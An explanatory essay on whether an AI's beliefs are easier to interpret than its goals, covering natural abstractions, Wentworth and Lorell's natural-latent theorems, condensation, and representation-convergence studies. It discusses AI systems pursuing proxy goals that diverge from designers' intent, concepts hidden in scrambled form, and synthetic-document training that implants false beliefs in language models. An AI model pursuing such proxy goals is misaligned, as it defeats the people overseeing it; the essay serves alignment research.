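# Natural abstractions and whether an AI's beliefs are easier to read than its goals

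## The claim that beliefs are easier to read than goals

AI safety researchers want to know what any powerful AI system believes to be true and what it is trying to bring about. Engineers don't write either into the system directly. Nearly all current AI runs on neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers that a training process adjusts gradually until the outputs score well. Engineers choose the data and the scoring, but not what the individual numbers come to represent. The field of interpretability tries to work that out after training.

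One view within that field holds that an AI's beliefs should be fairly easy to put into human terms, because the world leads every learner towards much the same concepts, many of which people already have. On this view, the AI's goals may be hard or impossible to put into human terms, because nothing similar leads learners towards the same goals. The view combines a hypothesis about concepts with a claim about training, and a person could accept either one without the other.

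### World models, goals and legibility

An AI's beliefs are in its world model, the part of its learned structure that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares it to a snow globe that the system carries inside itself and can consult before acting. Researchers use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu contrasts a world model with a policy, the rule a system uses to pick its next action.

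Much of a world model consists of latent variables, which are quantities the model infers but does not observe directly. For example, people infer a room's temperature from the number on a thermometer, and the temperature explains both that number and the motion of the air molecules. A mind's ontology is the whole set of concepts it uses to represent the world.

An AI's goal is whatever its choices in fact steer towards. This is easy to confuse with the reward, the score that training gives the AI (or the loss, an error score that training pushes down). Suppose engineers train a heating controller and reward it whenever the thermometer on the wall shows 20 degrees. The thermometer works throughout training, so "keep the room at 20" and "keep the thermometer at 20" earn the same reward. If the controller ends up steering by the thermometer, it has a proxy goal, which matched the training signal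 on the training cases but differs from what the designers intended. If someone later hangs a lamp beside the thermometer, the lamp will warm the thermometer and the controller will let the room go cold.

Must a capable system have a world model at all? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions it must. They consider an agent in a finite environment that it can fully observe, and give it goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence. The agent need not be perfect. Its chance of success only has to reach a fraction 1 − δ of the best achievable chance, on every such goal. Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Then anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover an estimate *P̂* with

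$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to give the agent either-or goals, in which it must choose between two incompatible sub-goals, and observe which it pursues. Each choice gives some information about which option is likelier to succeed, and enough choices give a close estimate of the probability. For a fifty-fifty transition and an agent that performs at 90% of the optimum, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth when *n* is 51, and within about 0.03 when *n* is 501. The result does not apply to agents that care only about the very next step, and Richens and colleagues show that nothing useful about the environment can be recovered from those agents' policies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem beyond fully observed environments and needs a narrower range of goals.

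So the information is in there. That is some way short of its being legible, which here means having a short and faithful translation into human concepts that people can find and check. Legibility has three parts:

- **Existence:** some human concept matches the AI's concept.
- **Finding:** people can locate it inside the network.
- **Use:** the network relies on it when it predicts and chooses, so that it is more than an idle by-product.

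A network could contain a concept that nobody is able to find. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, gives an extreme example using a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In the information-theoretic sense, the scrambled version of a message contains everything the original does, yet nobody can recover the original from it. A network could in principle hold a human concept in this form. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher behind most of the work on natural abstractions, acknowledges in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and still behave optimally. He doubts that trained systems look like that, because he expects training to favour solutions that survive small changes to their data or their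 internal numbers. The theorems on world models do not cover this expectation about training.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The physical world allows compact summaries: what matters about a system for predicting distant things is far less than a complete description of it.
2. Different learners converge on roughly the same summaries.
3. Human concepts are among those summaries.
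4. Training puts no comparable pressure on goals.
5. A goal shaped by a proxy may therefore match no human concept.

Conclusion: the concepts in an AI's world model are more legible than its goals.

The first three premises make up the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) under the names abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility. A natural abstraction is a compact summary of part of the world that many different learners would come to use because it keeps the information that matters for predicting distant things. His examples are mostly physical. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. In a box of bouncing balls, chaos soon erases the information about where each ball started, leaving only the total energy, the number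 of balls and the volume of the box, the quantities that appear in the ideal gas law. Billions of things might affect the speed of a sled on a slope, but controlling about a dozen is enough to make the speed repeatable.

Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as closer to mathematics. He and David Lorell have since proved theorems about "natural latents", which give conditions under which two minds must share a concept. On AXRP, he argues for human-compatibility from how children learn words. If a picture is a string of a million bits, there are 2 to the power of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> ways to sort all possible pictures into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> labelled examples. A baby needs only one or two, so it must already be inclined towards a tiny set of candidate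 concepts. If the world supplies that set, other learners should be inclined towards it too.

The arithmetic is convincing, but the last step is weaker. Babies and the adults who teach them share a brain design, which could explain the shortlist just as well. So Chan, Lang and Jenner treat agreement among humans as only weak evidence about minds in general.

*Natural Abstractions* also breaks convergence into narrower claims. One of these, that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, matters a good deal for legibility. A learner could track a gear's rotation speed and its temperature as two separate quantities, or it could track some weighted mixture of the two. Changing the weights gives an endless family of slightly different concepts. If learners can settle on any of them, an AI's concept may be close to a human one without being the same, and that might not be close enough. When the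 paper appeared, no theorem showed that abstractions are discrete or that different learners must converge. AISafety.info, an introductory site, reports that the available data from humans, animals and current AI fit the hypothesis, and that there are no data for generally superhuman systems.

Premise 4 comes from a different source, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosts it on its website. According to item 21, there is something like a single right answer to what the environment is like. When a system holds a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". The prediction fails, the loss goes up, and training corrects the fault. Yudkowsky sees unlimited freedom in what a system's goals can be. A goal can agree with the loss function on every case in training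 and disagree with it elsewhere, and training does not correct the difference. His example is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for leaving descendants, but it produced a species that can land on the Moon and no longer cares very much about leaving as many descendants as possible.

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will, not that its beliefs will be legible. In item 33 of the same list he writes that AI does not think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". The two views are consistent because feedback corrects bad predictions, whatever concepts were used to make them. Two forecasters could both be right about tomorrow's rain while tracking quite different variables, and neither would be corrected. Item 21 therefore gives a reason to expect accurate beliefs, but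 inferring that those beliefs are readable also requires convergence and human-compatibility, which Yudkowsky rejects.

Premise 5 also needs some care, because a proxy goal can be easy to understand. "Keep the thermometer at 20" is the wrong goal, but anyone can understand it. The problem in premise 5 arises if the controller steers by some blend of the thermometer reading, the hum of the boiler and the hour of the day that happened to track the reward in training but that no language has a word for. Under premise 5, this is only a possibility. The strength of the conclusion depends on how often it happens, and none of the five premises includes an estimate of that.

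### Reading the world model first

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, independent alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis bases a plan on this contrast. He argues that tools for reading and editing an AI's world model would be enough to align the AI, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. Engineers could use the concepts in the world model to retrain the system to pursue what they mean instead of an easily measured stand-in. Or they could discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on top of it, so that the new system wouldn't inherit the old one's goals.

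Ruthenis's first reason for thinking the world model is the easiest part to read is the natural abstraction hypothesis. His second reason, which concerns interfaces, does not depend on that hypothesis. He expects that wherever two complex, specialised systems work side by side, a channel will form between them that carries compressed messages in a stable format, much as grammar gives a format to sentences. An AI's planner and all its learned rules of thumb would have to look things up in its world model. Any of them might need any concept, so the concepts should all be in one consistent format, and researchers who worked out that format could read the whole model at once.

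Nothing similar applies to the internal workings of goals and heuristics. Their inputs and outputs have to fit the common format, but no other part of the system needs to read what happens in between, which Ruthenis expects to be "totally incomprehensible and ad-hoc". People could still decipher it one piece at a time. He places plans somewhere in the middle because the planner must be able to reread its earlier plans. This favours a stable format, though perhaps a far more complicated one that differs from one AI to the next.

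The interface argument seems to me-free eyes plausible as far as it goes, but consistent is a weaker property than human.

A perfectly uniform code can still represent concepts that no human has. The argument therefore addresses how easily we could find human concepts in an AI, and leaves the question of whether they are there to the natural abstraction hypothesis. A commenter on the post made the related point that even a strong version of the hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural abstraction, that the AI has learned faithfully, and that humans can grasp. The concepts of a tree and a dog probably meet all three conditions.

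Another reason to start with beliefs, which does not depend on either argument, is that someone who knows what an AI believes can learn more about its goals from watching what it does. Richens and colleagues point out that planning works out a policy from a goal and a world model, their own theorem recovers a world model from a policy and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a goal from a policy and a world model.

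### Evidence from edited facts

Ruthenis's plan assumes that there is one world model to read, but he reports evidence that current language models lack one. The evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, a method for changing a single stored fact by altering a few of a model's internal numbers. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model describes the tower as being there but does not mention it when asked about Rome, as it should if it stored all its information about Rome in one place. Edits to facts about cheese likewise fail to carry over to particular cheeses. The paper itself lists the one-way effect as a limitation, because a model stores "the Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from the corresponding fact about Seattle, and changing both takes two edits.

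Ruthenis considers three explanations for why researchers have not found a unified world model in current AI models. The models may have one that researchers have failed to see, a unified model may become useful only at a higher level of ability, or there may be no pressure towards one at all. He favours a mixture of the first two because he thinks tasks affect one another. For example, an AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them does better if it connects the two, since a heated argument may explain a careless move.

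Later editing methods have done little better. *SUIT* (2025) tested three of them on 100 edits and checked whether facts that follow logically from the edit had also changed. The success rates were 19%, 21% and 26%. With two of the three methods, every answer was correct when the question only referred to the same subject by another name, so the edits themselves had worked but usually had not changed the facts that follow from them.

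Training a model on synthetic documents changes its beliefs more broadly than surgical editing does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if a false claim were true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The false belief affected outputs only indirectly related to baking temperatures, such as code for a smart oven, safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget. Surgical edits to the same facts again failed to spread.

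This weakens the ROME evidence somewhat, since the fault may lie partly in the editing method. It does not establish a single store of knowledge, because training may have changed many separate places in the model at once. The documents were deliberately varied and spelled out consequences of the false claim, and Slocum and colleagues found that this variety was a key driver of the spread. One of their models used a false inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified the same law as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it, so its world model seems to be compartmentalised.

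Ruthenis has since changed his approach. In *Research Agenda*, from September 2025, he proposes building a readable world model from scratch, with no agent attached, and remarks that neural networks may contain neat structures that nobody knows how to decode. He answers the objection that any advanced world model must be a mess by saying that human minds can read their own world models. That is true, but safety requires that outsiders be able to read an AI's world model.

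### Why this matters for honesty

An honest speaker says what it believes, so checking an AI's honesty means comparing its statements with its beliefs, which doesn't require knowing its goals. If beliefs are easier to read than goals, lie detection could work even on a system whose goals nobody understands. Researchers call the general problem of finding out what a model knows, regardless of what it says, "eliciting latent knowledge". Slocum and colleagues test whether a model believes a claim by checking whether the claim shapes its answers to related questions, whether the model keeps to it when challenged, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents other truths. The last check is unreliable on its own. When they only instructed a model to accept false claims, simple detectors trained on its internal activity classed most of them as true, but the model often dropped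 them under pressure.

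## When two minds are guaranteed to share a concept

The argument for readable beliefs depends on different learners arriving at the same concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised an old reason to doubt that they must, which is that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have radically different internal structures. Suppose two thermometers hang in one room. One model uses the air temperature to explain why their readings agree. Another treats the left-hand reading as basic and adds a rule for how far the right-hand reading tends to stray from it, without including air temperature at all. If both models give every pair of readings the same probability, no pair of readings can favour one model over the other.

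Training on predictions can't remove this kind of difference, because the two models always predict equally well. Yet people mostly understand one another's words, and separately trained networks often resemble one another inside. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for the conditions under which one mind can be certain that another has its concept, however strange the rest of the other's model is.

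### Alice, Bob and two conditions

Alice and Bob each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. The theorems concern two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas in one container. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, but they may disagree about everything else. Each of them also has a latent variable, Λ, that accounts for any correlation between X₁ and X₂, and these latent variables may be completely different.

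"Accounts for the correlation" has an exact meaning, which is mediation. The observed parts are independent of one another for anyone who knows the latent variable:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The standard example is a die of unknown bias. If the first rolls produce a lot of sixes, a sensible observer expects more sixes later, because the early rolls are evidence about the bias. The bias mediates between the early and later rolls, in the sense that an observer who already knows it learns nothing about the later rolls from the early ones.

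The other condition is redundancy, which holds when either part alone is enough to work out the latent variable. In symbols, there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ such that

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Temperature comes close to this, since measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same answer. But a single roll of a die gives almost no information about its bias, so Wentworth and Lorell treat the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the next 500 as X₂. Each batch then gives roughly the same estimate of the bias.

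A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both conditions. A variable can easily satisfy only one. A full list of the positions and speeds of the molecules in the left-hand chunk mediates, but nobody could work it out from the right-hand chunk. You can nearly always tell from either chunk whether the gas is above 20 degrees, but that variable does not mediate, because the exact temperature of the left-hand chunk still helps to predict the right-hand one.

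### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem connects the two conditions. If one variable, Λ, mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable, R, is redundant across them, then Λ determines R completely. The proof in the exact case is short:

1. Redundancy means that *f*₁(X₁) and *f*₂(X₂) both equal R.
2. Hold Λ at some value. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so *f*₁(X₁) and *f*₂(X₂) are independent too.
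3. These two quantities always agree. Suppose that R has some particular value with probability *p*. The chance that both quantities have that value is *p*, because they agree, and also *p*², because they are independent. So *p* = *p*², and *p* must be 0 or 1.
4. With Λ held still, then, R has only one possible value. Anyone who knows Λ can work out R.

Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that information found on both sides of the mediator must have passed through it, so the mediator must contain that information.

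Real cases only ever come close to these conditions, so the theorem needs a version with errors in it. The unit is the bit, and the entropy H of a variable is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed on average to pin it down. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows Λ obeys

$$H(R \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(R \mid X_1) + H(R \mid X_2)$$

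The first term on the right is the mediation error, which measures how much X₁ still reveals about X₂ once Λ is known. The other two are the redundancy errors, which each measure the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing only one part. These errors add, so small errors in the conditions produce a small error in the conclusion.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is approximately redundant, because the two batches nearly always have the same median.

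They fail to match only when the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the match is in doubt only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53, which are 6% of the possible biases. In that range, the second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty about the first median, and elsewhere it leaves almost none. The average is therefore roughly 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

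The general theorem, which counts the redundancy error twice, then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, out of the one bit the median contains. But Carol took her median from the first batch, so that batch determines it perfectly and one of the two redundancy errors is zero. Counting the errors separately tightens the guarantee to 0.058 bits. By direct calculation, someone who knows the bias has about 0.04 bits of uncertainty left about the median, so the theorem's bound is only somewhat loose here.

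### Translation in both directions

Now suppose Alice's latent variable is natural, and therefore redundant. Bob's latent variable mediates, since he too has to explain the correlation between the two parts. By the theorem, Bob's variable determines Alice's, so someone could in principle compute her concept from his variable. This holds whatever variable he uses to explain the correlation, so Alice doesn't need to know how he thinks.

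Wentworth and Lorell show that no weaker condition would give Alice the same guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. Once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it, so X₁ trivially satisfies mediation. This is the thermometer model with no air temperature in it. Bob could equally use X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of whatever Bob might use, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So among variables that mediate, the natural ones are exactly those guaranteed to be a function of any mediating variable Bob might use.

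The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob uses the complete state of the left-hand chunk as his latent variable, Alice can extract the temperature from it, but her temperature leaves most of that state undetermined. Likewise, if people take Alice's place and an AI takes Bob's, the theorem guarantees that our natural latents are somewhere in the AI's model, but not that each of the AI's concepts has a counterpart in ours. A guarantee in both directions requires the AI's latent variables to be natural as well, in which case the two sets determine each other.

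The theorem is about idealised Bayesian agents, but it applies fairly directly to neural networks. Suppose a network reads X₁, passes it through an internal layer, and predicts X₂ from that layer as accurately as anyone could from X₁. Then X₁ adds nothing about X₂ given the layer's contents, so the layer is a mediator and determines every natural latent over the pair. A network that predicts one end of the gas from the other this accurately must therefore encode the temperature in that layer, possibly in a form that nobody can decode.

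Convergence in the sense of premise 2 would require learners not only to have this information but also to settle on the natural latent as a distinct concept, separate from other detail. Wentworth and Lorell also argue for this, but less formally. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. They expect systems with limited internal bandwidth to be pushed towards the smallest mediator, and systems that must cope with losing any single input to be pushed towards redundant information. This is plausible, but the theorems don't include a learning process, so they can't establish how strong these pressures are.

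### When there is something to share

A natural latent does not always exist. In the exact case, one exists only if some fact can be read from either part alone and accounts for all the correlation between them. In a table of probabilities with the values of X₁ down the side and those of X₂ along the top, this means that the non-zero entries fall into separate blocks, X₁ and X₂ are independent inside each block, and the natural latent is the label of the block.

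Most tables don't look like that. For example, two bits might match 90% of the time, with every combination possible. Neither bit then reveals any fact about the other with certainty, so there is no exact natural latent. The approximate candidates are poor. A constant is perfectly redundant but leaves a mediation error of 0.53 bits. Using the first bit as the latent removes the mediation error but leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty for anyone who sees only the second. If the bits match 99.9% of the time, that uncertainty falls to about 0.01 bits, and the first bit becomes a good approximate natural latent.

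Premise 1, that the world allows compact summaries, therefore becomes the physical claim that distant parts of the world are linked by many near-certain constraints and have little correlation beyond them. A gas in equilibrium fits this claim because chaotic motion scrambles everything except the temperature. Any system with a clean separation of timescales also fits. Over some period, one component of its state almost certainly persists while the rest gets thoroughly mixed, so the states at the start and end share that component and approximately nothing else. How much of the world behaves like this is an empirical question that no theorem about Alice and Bob could settle.

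Even 500 rolls of the die don't reveal its exact bias, so the exact bias is not strictly redundant. A coarsely rounded bias can be recovered from either batch, but it mediates less well, because the part lost in rounding still correlates the batches. For cases like this, Wentworth and Lorell have also used a looser, "stochastic" definition, in which each part needs only to give as much information about the latent variable as both parts together. In an example from a commenter on their work, temperature affects whether a mirror fogs and whether someone has goosebumps. Suppose that once you know either one, learning the other adds no information about the temperature. Neither reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is a natural latent only in the looser sense. But each does reveal a cruder variable, roughly whether it is cold enough for fog.

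In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a looser natural latent always comes with a strict one nearby, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then showed that a result it relied on was false. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) recovered that result with a different measure of error, and a new proof of the full statement followed in August 2026. The translation theorem used only the strict definition, so it never depended on the false result.

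### The 2023 critique

Two years before *Natural Latents*, Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed Wentworth's mathematics. They thought he had made real conceptual progress but that important parts of the theory were missing. Wentworth agreed with much of their assessment.

One complaint was about the "telephone theorem", the best-developed result at the time, which is named after the children's game. As a message passes along a chain of variables, information about the starting point can never increase, so it eventually levels off, and what survives is whatever each further link passes on. The theorem describes only the end of an infinite chain, whereas useful concepts apply at moderate distances. A gear's rotation, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. The theorem also leaves open whether the surviving information is compact, because if every link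 copies the message perfectly, the "summary" at the far end is the whole message. Wentworth conceded both points, admitting that he had been overexcited when he described the low-dimensional summaries as basically proven and that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

*Natural Latents* largely fixes the problem with limits. Its theorems apply to two finite observations and come with explicit error bounds, as in the coin example. The theorems still don't show that natural latents are compact, or that the world has many of them.

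Wentworth also accepted that his results did not cover encoding, the form in which a mind stores its information. The 2025 theorems don't cover it either, so a network that held a concept in scrambled form would still satisfy them. The theorems can help with existence, one of the three parts of legibility, but not with the other two, finding and use.

Wentworth and Jenner disagreed about the choice of variables. If two particles always sit close together, either far to the left or far to the right, each particle's position shows which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles. The midpoint still shows the side but the gap doesn't, so the information is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't moved. Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred way to divide things up,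 because influences travel locally, and that no sensible learner would use variables that combine distant regions of space. Jenner remained sceptical, because a centre of mass does combine distant regions and is a reasonable thing to track.

The 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob agree on some way of dividing what they observe into X₁ and X₂. That seems a mild assumption for humans and a robot moving through the same rooms, but it is a stronger one for an AI whose observations are fragments of text, or readings from instruments that people have never used.

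The critics also worried about the shortage of experiments. They pointed out that the project had set out to test an empirical hypothesis but had produced no major test almost two years after its announcement. Wentworth answered that he ran experiments to guide his own thinking more than to convince anyone else. That is a reasonable way to do early research, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging the hypothesis.

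### When the predictions almost agree

The theorem allows mediation and redundancy to hold only approximately, but it requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell had already found, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), that nearly equal predictions don't always lead to nearly equivalent natural latents.

Two agents can assign nearly the same probability to every event and still have different natural latents. Let X₁ and X₂ each be a string of a million random bits. Alice is sure that the strings are unrelated. Bob agrees, except that he thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that one string is an exact copy of the other. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most one in a thousand. Alice's natural latent is empty, because in her model there is no correlation to explain. Bob's is the shared string if there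 is one, and "none" otherwise. It has an entropy of about 1,000 bits, and nothing in Alice's model corresponds to it.

This is probably the most worrying of the limits for human and machine concepts. An AI that predicts better than people must make slightly different predictions, and the difference may well lie in rare coincidences that people have ruled out. The two could still agree exactly about the parts of the world that both already predict about as well as possible, such as where a dropped cup will land.

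*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) offers a partial remedy. If several models are combined in a weighted average, and a latent variable stays natural however the weights change, then it is approximately natural for every model in the mix. The post's example is a set of models of share prices. If "market conditions" passes this test, every model takes market conditions into account. If one of the models just returns random prices, the test fails. Researchers can use this test, but only if they have access to all the models.

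### Condensation

A natural latent is a single piece of shared information, but the world has more structure than that. Nearly every glimpse of a tree reveals its position and rough shape, but only some glimpses reveal its branches. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers systems of many overlapping concepts.

Demski (2025) explains the theory in *Condensation* with the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. Information relevant to several questions should go into its own notebook with several tags, so that the clerk never fetches it twice. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, and the amount of text is their entropy.

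Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two from that topic: cat or dog, hammer or saw. A question about the first two words needs three bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The cost depends on the filing:

| How the information is filed | Cost of a question about words 1 and 2 |
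|---|---|
| Each word stored whole | 4 bits |
| Topic stored once, with tags for all three words | 3 bits |
| Topic stored with tags for words 2 and 3 only, and a second time inside word 1, which is stored whole | 4 bits |

Only the middle arrangement answers every possible question using the least possible information, which Eisenstat calls a perfect condensation. His agreement theorem applies to any two perfect condensations of the same observations. For any group of those observations, the latent variables in one condensation that bear on the whole group, including those that also bear on other observations, together determine the corresponding variables in the other. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that Wentworth and Lorell's result for two natural latents is a special case of this theorem. It also shows that one good condensation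 yields many natural latents, one for each group of observations that has no finer shared structure inside it.

This makes progress on premise 2 by giving conditions for sharing a whole system of concepts. The conditions are demanding, though, and Demski points out that some data has no perfect or even approximate condensation. He also notes that the theory measures how much information must be fetched but not how much computation it takes to use it. The results also depend on the seemingly artificial rule that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag.

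Eisenstat has been relaxing the requirements. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026) he considers a random walk, a path that moves up or down by chance at each step. Two analysts can describe the path using variables that summarise ever shorter stretches, but cut it at different points. Their variables don't match one to one, but a few of one analyst's variables should determine each of the other's. If human and machine concepts are related like this, translation would be possible but rarely word for word. Eisenstat also says that the theory needs less artificial examples.

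Kirchner began testing the theory on small language models. He extracted candidate concepts from their internal activity in several ways and computed how well each set condensed the text. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, few of which are active at once) got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did better than the alternatives on the opening words of children's stories. It did worse than an older statistical method when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because it split that one concept into many yes-or-no features. Kirchner did not test the agreement theorem, which would require checking whether two high-scoring sets of concepts match. The theory also includes no procedure for finding a good set.

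### Why the guarantee does not extend to goals

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about everything the theorem covers. They make the same predictions about the gas in a room, and both explain them by its temperature. But Alice wants the room at 20 degrees, and Bob wants it as cold as possible. Each goal is a ranking of outcomes, which we can write as a function *U* that gives every temperature a score.

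*U* does not appear in the theorem. The assumptions are mediation, redundancy, and agreement on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, all of which concern how latent variables relate to observations. They would still hold if Bob's ranking were reversed, or replaced with a score so complicated that no human language has a word for what it favours. Since the assumptions are compatible with every possible ranking, the theorem gives no reason to expect one over another. It does apply to the concepts a goal refers to, if those are natural latents. Bob's goal refers to temperature, and Alice can find temperature in his model, but she can't learn from the theorem whether he likes it high or low.

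A goal can become a natural latent in somebody else's world model. If Carol sees Bob open the windows on Monday and switch off the boiler on Tuesday, his taste for cold explains both actions, and she could have guessed it from either. Another observer with the same evidence should infer an equivalent variable. But neither observer can distinguish between goals that would have produced the same behaviour in the situations they saw. Two people watching the heating controller from the earlier example would agree about what it was doing, but until someone hung the lamp, neither could tell whether it was controlling the room's temperature or the thermometer's reading.

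## Whether separately trained networks represent the world alike

The theorems about natural latents don't cover learning, so they can't settle premise 2, the claim that different learners converge. Researchers can test that claim on existing neural networks.

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, one for each neuron, called its representation of that input. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same items, measure how similar each network's representations are for every pair of items, and compare the two sets of similarities. Matching up individual neurons doesn't work, because a number in one network's list need not correspond to any number in the other's.

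### Two ways to compare networks

Suppose the items are the words cat, dog, hammer and saw. For each network, researchers fill in a table *K* with the similarity of every pair of words. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares overall geometry, using the whole of both tables. After subtracting averages from each table, so that only differences between items count, researchers compute

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}$$

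The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. The denominator rescales the total so that two tables with the same pattern score 1.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses less of the table. For each of the *n* items, researchers list the *k* most similar items in each network and find the share that appears in both lists:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

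Suppose both networks give every word a similarity of 1 with itself and every animal–tool pair a similarity of 0. One network gives cat–dog and hammer–saw a similarity of 0.9, and the other gives them 0.1. Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour score for *k* = 1 is a perfect 1. But the CKA is about 0.71, because one network puts cat and dog in almost the same place and the other makes them nearly unrelated.

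A high score on either measure doesn't mean that two concepts are stored in the same numbers. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on pairs of artificial languages that had the same deeper grammar but different words. A sentence and its translation ended up with similar neighbours. But a detector trained to read a shared grammatical feature in one language failed on the other unless the training data contained enough mixed-language sentences. So a tool for reading concepts may not carry over even where the neighbours match.

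### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners there see of real objects.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks had very similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied. It also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to images that a vision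 model also represented as similar.

Huh and colleagues give reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that has to do many tasks. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to reach it, whereas small ones may learn different approximations. Huh and colleagues accept that networks can converge only on what their inputs have in common. Touch, for example, gives the shape of an object but not its colour.

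The agreement they found was above chance but modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one vision model and one language model, using the same 1,024 items and ten neighbours per item. On average, the two models shared about 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

### Correcting for width and depth

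Two unrelated networks ought to score about zero, but with CKA they usually don't. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the score to expect when someone pairs the items at random:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{m-1}$$

Here *m* is the number of items, and *r* is roughly the number of dimensions over which a network spreads its representations. For pure noise measured on 1,024 items, the formula gives about 0.5 in 1,024 dimensions and about 0.8 in 4,096. Larger networks tend to have wider layers, so their CKA scores can rise with size even if the networks have nothing in common. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level is *k*/(*m* − 1) at any width.

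*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes both this effect of width and a similar effect of depth. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks to compare, so they often try every combination and report the best score. A 12-layer network and a 32-layer network give 384 combinations. The best of 384 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 50, so deeper networks look more alike.

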